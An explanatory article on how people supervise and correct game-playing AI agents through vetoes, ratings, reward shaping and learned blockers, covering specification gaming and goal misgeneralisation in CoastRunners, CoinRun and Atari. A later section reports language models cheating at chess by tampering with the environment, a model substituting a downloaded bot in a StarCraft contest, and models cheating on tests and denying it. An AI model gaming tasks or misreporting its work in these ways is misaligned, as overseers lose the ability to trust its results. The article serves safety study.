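# Supervising a game-playing AI agent: how people correct it without taking the controls

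## What it means to correct a playing agent without taking the controls

A game-playing agent is a learned program that observes a video game and chooses the inputs a human player would otherwise make. Supervising such an agent means watching it play, judging its choices and changing its behaviour while leaving it at the controls. Current agents descend from the Deep Q-Network, which DeepMind trained to play 49 Atari games and described in *Nature* in 2015. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) traces their development from there to AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, and to SIMA 2, which takes instructions in plain language and plays three-dimensional games with keyboard and mouse.

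An agent can learn a game with nobody watching. An engineer writes a reward function that scores what happens in the game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to score higher. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that this often fails on harder problems because a correct reward function is difficult to write and some mistakes are too harmful for the agent to learn from making them. A person who watches may know what the reward function leaves out, but it is hard to get that knowledge into the agent at the speed of a game without playing in its place.

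### Who does what

The agent plays, and a supervisor watches and may correct it. Someone else may have set the objective, usually by writing the reward function, and a developer can change the agent itself. One person often does several of these jobs. In the Atari experiments in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers watched the agents play, and their team had decided which outcomes counted as catastrophes. But someone who buys a finished game may supervise a bot in it without being able to change its objective or its network.

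Abel and colleagues put a "protocol program" between the agent and the game. The program can alter the observations and rewards sent to the agent, and the actions sent to the game. The supervisor works only through this program and doesn't need to know how the agent works internally, so the same set-up fits any agent. However, the agent cannot query the supervisor, and a supervisor who does not know how the agent learns cannot pick the most useful advice. Retraining the agent or rewriting its software still takes a developer.

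*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts users by how much control they keep. An "operator" directs all the work, and a "collaborator" can take over at any time. A "consultant" can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take control. An "approver" signs off on actions when the agent asks, and an "observer" has only an off-switch. A game supervisor who never takes the controls mostly resembles the consultant, with some of the approver's power to refuse an action. Unlike the approver, who waits for a request, the supervisor usually has to notice the mistake unprompted.

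### One maze and one mistake

A small maze, adapted from one that Abel and colleagues use, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent stands at a junction, with a lava pit immediately to its right and the exit just beyond the pit. It can reach the exit safely by moving down, right, right, and up. Reaching the exit gives a reward of +1, falling into the lava gives −200, and either event ends the game. Every other move gives 0.

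The *observation* is the information the game gives the agent at a given moment, here a picture of the maze. The *action* is the input the agent chooses, here one of four directions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step of that game. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions, often by giving each action a probability. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to accumulate.

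Rewards arrive at different times, so training usually works with the *discounted return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the safe path returns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 because its only reward comes on the fourth move. Designers can also drop the discount, as Vinyals and colleagues did for AlphaStar so that its return would reflect the goal of winning. AlphaStar received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

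The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent that then takes the safe path, Q(junction, down) is 0.73. Going left bumps into a wall and wastes one move, so Q(junction, left) is 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66. Q(junction, right) is −200. An agent that chooses actions by these values has only estimates of them. Suppose this agent has never encountered lava and its network treats the pit as floor. The exit then appears to be two moves away, the estimate for going right is 0.9, and the agent proposes to walk into the lava.

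### What each correction changes

The supervisor's options range from stopping the game, which leaves the agent unchanged, to retraining the agent, which can change everything it does. One option, editing the harness, applies only to agents built on a language model. The harness is the prompt, tools, memory and helper agents that connect the model to the game.

| Correction | This move | Next move | Next game |
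|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or pause | The agent stays at the junction | After a pause, it proposes right again | Same mistake |
| Veto the move | The step into the lava never reaches the game | The agent chooses again, and may propose right again | Same mistake, unless the agent learned from a penalty or a program repeats the veto |
| Rate the play | Too late, if the rating follows the move | None: the lava ended the game | Going right becomes less likely, if the agent learns from ratings |
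| Mark a recording | No effect | No effect | No effect until a developer trains on the marks |
| Instruct: "go round the pit" | The agent goes down, if it can follow the instruction | It continues round the pit | Same mistake, unless someone repeats or stores the instruction |
| Switch bot or style | A more cautious policy goes down | It continues round the pit | Still cautious while the setting lasts; the old policy keeps its flaw |
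| Edit the harness | A warning in the prompt steers the agent down, if it arrives in time | The warning still applies | The warning still applies |
| Retrain | No effect | No effect | A new policy goes down, and may play differently elsewhere too |
| *Takeover, for comparison* | The human steps down | The human walks on | Same mistake, unless a developer trains on the human's moves |

Few corrections are both quick enough to prevent damage and lasting. Switching policies can be both, but only if someone has prepared the other policy beforehand, and editing the harness can be both only if the agent reads text.

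A veto needs a rule for what happens to the agent when its move is blocked. In Abel and colleagues' version, the agent stays where it was and receives a reward of −200 or worse, which makes it less likely to try the move again. The agent isn't told that a person stepped in. The supervisor's knowledge can be imperfect. Suppose their estimates of Q are wrong by at most β, and they veto only moves that look more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. Abel and colleagues prove that such vetoes never remove the best move, since it can look at most β worse than it is and a rival at most β better. They also prove that every remaining move is worth at most 4β less than the best. In the maze, a supervisor whose estimates are off by as much as 0.1 can safely veto the lava, which looks some 200 points worse than going down. The proof assumes that somebody checks every move, which in the Atari experiments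 meant watching every frame for about four and a half hours.

Rating looks easier than vetoing, but it is less clear what a rating means. If the supervisor's ratings are added to the agent's reward, they can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the supervisor gives 0.5 for each step forward along the safe path and nothing for steps back. Walking straight out then returns 0.73 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or about 2.45. Pacing forever between the junction and the square below it returns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so an agent that maximises its return would keep pacing rather than leave.

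Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to fix this. Each square gets a number φ, called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γφ(s′) − φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, and φ is 0 at the junction and 1 on the square below, stepping down earns 0.9. Stepping back loses 1, which is discounted to 0.9 because it comes one step later. Pacing between the two squares therefore earns no extra reward overall, and the best policy doesn't change.

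*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the difference between human feedback and an ordinary reward as the main theoretical result of this line of work. In TAMER, a method from 2009, the agent learns to predict the human's ratings and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. Later methods treat a rating as information about the policy, roughly "that was the wrong thing to do there". They also account for people rating the same move differently depending on how the agent has been playing.

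Choosing among finished policies avoids the problem, because the agent has nothing new to learn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) chooses from a bank of pre-trained policies to approximate fine-tuning with less compute. A single network can also play in several styles. AlphaStar's policy took an extra input that summarised a strategy from human games, such as the order of constructing buildings.

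Retraining can change an agent's behaviour the most, but it usually takes the most time and computing power. Vinyals and colleagues trained each AlphaStar agent for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors. When the game's publisher, Blizzard, changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's public test, the team did not retrain it. AlphaStar played only on the four maps that remained from the old set.

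### Where correction ends and takeover begins

In the broad sense, a correction is any input from the supervisor that changes what the agent does while the agent keeps choosing its own actions. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "corrective feedback" only when the human supplies a better action or stretch of play. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) uses "correction" for direct edits or fixes, and has other names for ratings and instructions.

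That last condition rules out takeover, in which the supervisor plays in the agent's place for a time. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes a robotics example, HG-DAgger, in which a human takes control when the robot's behaviour becomes unsafe. The agent chooses nothing during the takeover, but it can learn from it afterwards, and some of the methods that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews count the start of an intervention as a negative reward.

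When a supervisor vetoes an agent's move, another action has to replace it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sets out the options for automatic safety filters. A filter can let the agent choose only among safe actions, execute the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, or substitute an unrelated safe action, chosen either at random or by a failsafe controller. A human can act as that controller. The less the substitute depends on the agent's proposal, the harder it is to say that the agent is still playing.

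In the system Saunders and colleagues built, a human overseer blocked the agent's catastrophic actions and sent safe ones to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty each time. The human was playing for that one step, but it still seems right to count this as a veto, because the agent proposes the very next move and the overseer needs no skill at the game. The overseer only has to see that a catastrophe is imminent and supply an action that averts it. But if the agent proposes moving into lava twenty times in a row, the human has chosen twenty consecutive moves, which is effectively a takeover. A reasonable test is whether the sequence of moves as a whole came from the agent's policy.

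### What changes when the game is live

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the game waits while the agent decides. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes a real-time environment that moves on at a fixed interval and applies a null action if the agent hasn't acted by then. The supervisor has the same time limit. A veto can take an hour in a maze that waits, but a late veto in a live game does nothing because the game can't be returned to the point of decision.

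At 60 frames per second, one frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as a shape appeared. Participants averaged 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for equipment delays, which is 13 or 14 frames. A supervisor also has to judge the move. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had people press one button for a blue letter P and another for similar letters, and the average rose to 550 milliseconds, or 33 frames. Judging a move in a strategy game must usually take longer than that. The letter test also lasted only about five minutes, too short to show the lapses of attention that occur over hours of watching.

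Most agents do not act on every frame, but they can still be too fast for a supervisor. AlphaStar observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average, needed about 110 more to act, and could make up to 22 actions in five seconds. It would often have acted again before a person had finished judging its last move. Some dangers need even earlier warning. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a slow car can brake at the last second, but the supervisor of a fast car must see the trouble well before the crash. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by slowing the game down while the human watched.

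That remedy is not available when other people are playing. A game on a public server runs at one speed for everyone, and mistakes by an agent or its supervisor can spoil other people's matches. Publishers restrict bots partly for this reason. Blizzard's game licence (2024) forbids any software "not expressly authorized by Blizzard" that automates control of a game. The developer of the fighting game Brawlhalla confirmed permanent bans in October 2026 for players who cheat with bots, according to GamerHeadlines' *Brawlhalla Anti-Cheat Update* (2026). Google DeepMind's current research on the space game EVE Online begins in an offline copy, and Moufarek and Bolton write that agents would reach the live game only once their capabilities are mature.

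In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that experimental versions of AlphaStar would join the European ladder, the ranked system that pairs StarCraft II players of similar strength, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* stated that only players who opted in could meet the agent, that nobody would know which matches it was playing, and that the results would count towards players' ratings as usual. AlphaStar would not learn from these games. Most players opted in, and the final version ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the server.

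The agent did not learn while playing on the ladder, so it improved only when DeepMind entered a later snapshot from training. DeepMind entered three snapshots in all. If an opponent had found a flaw mid-match, it would have stayed until the match ended. Something like this had happened in January 2019, when the professional player MaNa won an exhibition match by exploiting AlphaStar's poor handling of its units. The ladder experiment had a different weakness, which was that the agent's accounts stood out. Scientific American reported that some players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and saw actions in the replays that a human could hardly perform. DeepMind stopped the trial of the second snapshot while its rating was still climbing, and spread the last version's games over several accounts.

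## Agents that play well for the wrong goal: CoastRunners, CoinRun and chess

The agent in the maze headed for the lava because it misjudged a single move. Other agents choose their moves well but have learned the wrong goal, which happens in two main ways. In *specification gaming*, the agent is rewarded for behaviour that the designers did not want, and learns it. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that earns just as much reward during training, so the error shows only when the situation changes.

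Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralisation, where the feedback is underspecified and several goals fit everything that happened in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that games its specification scores highly on the reward as written, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on it.

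To correct specification gaming, people therefore have to improve the reward and retrain the agent. In goal misgeneralisation the reward was already right, so the agent has to train in situations where the intended goal and the accidental one lead to different behaviour, or a person has to indicate which goal they meant.

### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of specification gaming. Clark and Amodei had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people assume the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as a proxy reward, a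 measurable stand-in for what they wanted.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows how circling can beat racing. Suppose a race lasts at most 120 seconds and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that follows the course finishes in 90 seconds, hits 30 targets and receives a bonus of 50 for finishing. After 15 seconds and five targets, the course passes a lagoon. One circle there takes seven seconds and hits three targets, which reappear in time for the next circle. A boat that stays in the lagoon can complete 15 circles before time runs out:

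Finishing: 30 × 10 + 50 = 350 points

Circling: 5 × 10 + 15 × 30 = 500 points

Doubling the finishing bonus to 100 does not solve the problem. The boat can circle four times and still finish with two seconds to spare, which earns 120 + 300 + 100 = 520 points, while going straight round the course earns only 400. The potential-based rewards described for the maze don't help either, since they preserve the best policy, which here includes circling. A developer could instead make the targets stay down once the boat has hit them, so that circling earns nothing after the first lap. A supervisor whose ratings are added to the reward would need to subtract more than 30 points per circle.

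A person watching the real agent would have noticed the problem almost at once, since the boat was on fire and getting nowhere, but someone who saw only the scores would have thought it an excellent racer. That mistake could easily have happened, because OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

Noticing the problem is much quicker than fixing it. Steering the boat out of the lagoon would have helped for only a few seconds, because the unchanged policy would probably have steered it back. OpenAI suggested three longer-lasting remedies: having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, and training on many similar games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Clark and Amodei thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough, though they did not report trying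 it. They also warned that lessons from other games could mislead an agent. For example, if many racing games had taught it that leaving the road carries little penalty, it might treat doing so as harmless in a game where it isn't.

Saunders and colleagues encountered another score exploit in the Atari game Road Runner. Agents can also exploit a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgments.

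### The coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can play levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character touches an obstacle, reaches the coin or runs out of time. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like.

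Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it. The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots in new levels. The agents avoided enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so they seemed to have learned to go right.

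An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so a raw success rate alone is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The researchers attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

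Shah and colleagues checked this another way, by making the coin invisible. Their agent scored almost the same as when it could see the coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so the coin may have had some influence, though evidently a weak one.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could handle a coin placed anywhere.

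It is hard to know beforehand how much variation will be enough. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese spread over larger and larger areas around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though the corner had stopped being a reliable guide long before that.

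Colour can mislead an agent as well as position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, and someone who wanted the agent to seek lines would have had to foresee that ambiguity.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to choose the training levels automatically. Regret is the difference between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent gets:

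regret = best possible return − agent's return

Ordinary training maximises the average return, so a rare level with a misplaced coin has little effect on it. But an agent that runs past that coin has high regret on that level, so a method that minimises the worst regret has to account for it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average return, but not training that approximately minimises the worst regret. In small grid-based games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than plain random variation, although they did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. Someone also has to build the level generator so that it can move the coin.

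### What the supervisor would have seen

When the coin is at the end of every level, a supervisor could watch the CoinRun agent for days and find nothing to correct, because getting the coin and reaching the end look the same on screen. The supervisor first sees evidence of the wrong goal when the coin is somewhere else and the agent runs past it.

Even then, one level may not be enough. At the 59% success rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, an agent would collect the coin in three random levels in a row about one time in five (0.59³ ≈ 0.21). Missing the coin can also look like a simple mistake. The clearest sign of the wrong goal in their tests was an agent that reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

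The supervisor would have learned little from the agent's own estimates. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future return. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they rose near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. A display of these estimates would have shown the agent doing well as it left the coin behind. The actor and critic had also learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

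Perhaps the agent could alert the supervisor itself. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, stood in for the human and supplied the next action.

Asking for help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, probably because some of the help then came early enough to be useful. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal representation of the game did not include the coin. If so, the agent could not flag a misplaced coin, and the supervisor would have to notice the problem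 without its help.

A wrong goal can also become visible only partway through an ordinary game. Shah and colleagues built a small game in which the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect against monsters but earn no points. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, which was rarely long enough to destroy all the monsters, so collecting shields nearly always made sense. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Someone who watched only the start of the game would have seen sensible play. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem.

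Once a supervisor has spotted the wrong goal in CoinRun, correcting it may take very little of their time. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without giving it any rewards. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two guesses at the true reward, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". It then showed a person one image for each guess, and the person picked the right one. The agent trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training. The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that pursued the average of both guesses and needed no human choice.

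| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that always goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Agent trained after one human choice | 71.70% |

About half of the improvement over the standard agent came from the human choice. The correction held across 50,000 further levels with nobody stepping in, but the corrected agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of them. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, where the lead author works, so it is hard for others to check how much the result depends on the details. The person was also choosing between two guesses that the algorithm had already found, and the choice would not have helped if neither guess had been about the coin.

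### Are these just badly written rewards?

A bad reward is a fair explanation of what happened in CoastRunners. The score rewarded circling, and OpenAI itself called the reward function faulty. But the mistake is harder to avoid than it sounds, because the researchers used a score that the game's makers had designed, and it seemed to measure the right thing.

The explanation fails for CoinRun, where the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, exactly as the designers wanted. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so it isn't exploiting the reward. The designers also couldn't have prevented the failure by rewriting the reward for getting the coin. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that simply goes right will get as much of any such reward as one that seeks the coin.

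The sceptic can reply that the designers chose the levels badly, and that the levels are part of the specification too. This is a reasonable use of "specification", and the success of moving a few coins supports it. But the designers would then have to vary every feature of the game that might later change. Shah and colleagues point out that there are always many such features and that anticipating them is the core difficulty. Where a developer looks for the fault also matters, because reading the reward function might reveal the problem in CoastRunners but not in CoinRun, where the reward function is correct.

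One might also doubt that these agents have a wrong goal rather than simply being bad at unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one game. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward in the new situation is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability that a player pursuing a goal would produce this trajectory, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability that a fixed rule with no goal would produce it, averaged over many possible rules. The researchers tried this on a small grid with trajectories they had constructed. A player that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly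 becomes impractical in larger games, so for CoinRun the evidence is the agent's behaviour. It is fairly convincing, because an agent that was merely confused would not get past so many monsters on its way to the wall.

A better reason for scepticism is that researchers produced most of these failures deliberately, so they do not show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge designing many of their examples this way, but they also found one that nobody had planned. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it had trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could observe its penalties, and a supervisor could have seen them too, because the game displayed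 each player's total above its head.

### Language models at chess and StarCraft

A language model that plays a game usually has an instruction instead of a reward function, and it can game the instruction in much the same way. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several language models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reported that some of them interfered with the game environment instead of trying to win on the board. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, did this without any encouragement. The ordinary chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when the researchers prompted them.

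According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and R1 11%. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) puts the rate at 88% for o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model.

A supervisor who read the model's commands could have seen the interference as it began, while one who watched only the board would probably not have noticed until the position or the result stopped making sense. Chess also leaves more time for a veto than a real-time action game does, though the extra time helps only if the supervisor can recognise an improper command.

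The models were told to win, so the sceptic might now object that perhaps the researchers should also have told them to play fair. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested how far such additions help in eight settings, which included office tasks, programming and multiple-choice questions but no games. In one setting, a model was asked to summarise an article but given an empty file, and it gamed the task by making up a summary. In another, a model could meet its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings.

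The researchers then told the models not to use the exploit in each setting. This reduced gaming in all but one of the models, which had rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales task but declined much less in the programming tasks, so better instructions help, but not reliably. The researchers also knew every exploit in advance and could name it in the prompt, which someone supervising an agent in a new game could not do.

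Training seems to be part of the cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The increase was larger in programming tasks, which are common in that kind of training. A supervisor can discourage gaming with a prompt, but only the developer can change the training.

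Newer models have gamed a contest too. In StarSkirmish, language models compete at StarCraft: Brood War. Each has an hour to write a C++ bot, which then plays the matches. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing badly, and its bot downloaded and used Stardust, a strong bot that a human programmer had created in 2020, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), which quotes a report by Kotaku.

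The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored the earlier code and let the model continue. Two days later it had no wins and 1,000 losses. In the matches, the substitution might have looked like a sudden improvement in play, but anyone who read the code could have identified it. McPheeters's quick correction removed the borrowed bot but did not change the model, which could in principle try the same thing in the next contest.

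Most of the other evidence from 2026 comes from outside games, and it is mixed. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked. Questioning a model is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does. How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. According to *Every Model Cheats*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering.

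The same paper cites a test of 13 models in which the newest Claude models never cheated and DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. Closing loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 87.7%, a fix similar to stopping the CoastRunners targets from reappearing. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

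## Blocking single moves: three Atari games

A supervisor who cannot rely on the reward to rule out a bad move can veto it when the agent proposes it. In the lava maze, one veto was enough. A real agent may train for millions of moves, far more than anyone can watch, so researchers studying vetoes have mostly looked for ways to apply each one to more than one move.

### From a list of vetoes to a blocker

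In the scheme Abel and colleagues proposed, the program between the agent and the game stores every move the supervisor vetoes and the situation in which the agent tried it. The program then automatically blocks that move whenever the agent tries it again in the same situation. In a small maze, the supervisor can stop watching after the agent has tried each forbidden move once.

A stored list is of little use in a video game, where the same picture rarely appears twice. Abel and colleagues therefore suggested replacing the list with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The supervisor's decisions to block or allow moves provide the labels. If the classifier does well on labelled moves it did not train on, it takes over from the supervisor.

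They tested only a simple version, with no human and no pictures. In Catcher, a simplified relative of Pong, they set a speed limit for the paddle and wrote a program that blocked one agent's moves whenever they would break it. A second agent could break the limit but received a large penalty for doing so. After 400,000 actions the second agent was playing nearly as well as the first, but its total return was about five times worse. Blocking had mainly prevented serious mistakes while the first agent learned. The test didn't show whether a person could supply the vetoes or whether a classifier could learn from them.

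### Four and a half hours of watching

Two of the same researchers then worked with William Saunders and Girish Sastry on *Trial without Error*, which tested both. At each step the human saw the game state, s, and the agent's proposed action, a, and either allowed the action or replaced it with a safe one. When the human replaced an action, the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. The system recorded s, a and the human's decision. A *blocker* is a neural network trained on these records to imitate the human's vetoes.

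Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer allows moves that are merely poor. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What happened when the blocker stopped a move |
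|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent's move went ahead without the shot |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent received a penalty and chose again |

In Road Runner, the blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent could never run out of moves.

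After 4.5 hours of human vetoes in the slowed-down game, the researchers trained the blocker and let the agent play at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in place of the human. The blocker scores each proposed move and stops any that score above a threshold. A low threshold misses fewer catastrophes but stops more harmless moves, perhaps so many that the agent cannot learn the game. The researchers wanted no missed catastrophes, so they accepted some false alarms.

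For comparison, the researchers trained agents that went through the same period of human blocking but were afterwards only penalized for catastrophes, not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, such a large penalty was impossible because the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which makes the comparison less informative.

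Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths on Level 1 fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftyfold improvement that still leaves about 100 deaths per million frames. Blocking did not seem to hold back learning, and the blocked agents improved faster than those that received only penalties.

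The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including some that used a different learning algorithm and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. A few hours of vetoes therefore gave the researchers a safeguard they could reuse without more human time, at least for a danger this simple.

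### Why penalties were not enough

The agents that received only penalties caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them completely. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations in Pong. One was chance, because the agent picked its actions according to probabilities and would occasionally pick an unlikely one. The other was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training overwrites something a neural network has learned. (The name is unrelated to the catastrophes in the game.) Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer receives the penalty for entering it. As it trains on other situations, it can forget to avoid the zone, enter it again and have to relearn the lesson.

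To tell these apart, the researchers counted how often an agent protected by the blocker tried to enter the zone. They made the agent always take its most probable action to rule out chance, and switched off learning to rule out forgetting.

| Attempted catastrophes per game of Pong | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks actions by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

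Removing chance did not reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced them both with and without chance. The probability that a trained agent would choose the forbidden action also kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to three in ten. These results are good evidence of forgetting in Pong, but the researchers did not run the same test in the other games.

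Switching off learning is not much of a remedy during training, because the agent also stops improving. The blocker avoids the problem because it has finished training, but it has to stay in place, since the agent may propose the same bad move months later. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small world with lava and slippery ground, where an unprotected agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

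### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and scores by eating seed and knocking the coyote out. Staying alive on Level 1 is easy because the bird only has to keep running, but learned agents often die there on purpose. If an agent dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it scores more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The researchers call this form of specification gaming the score exploit.

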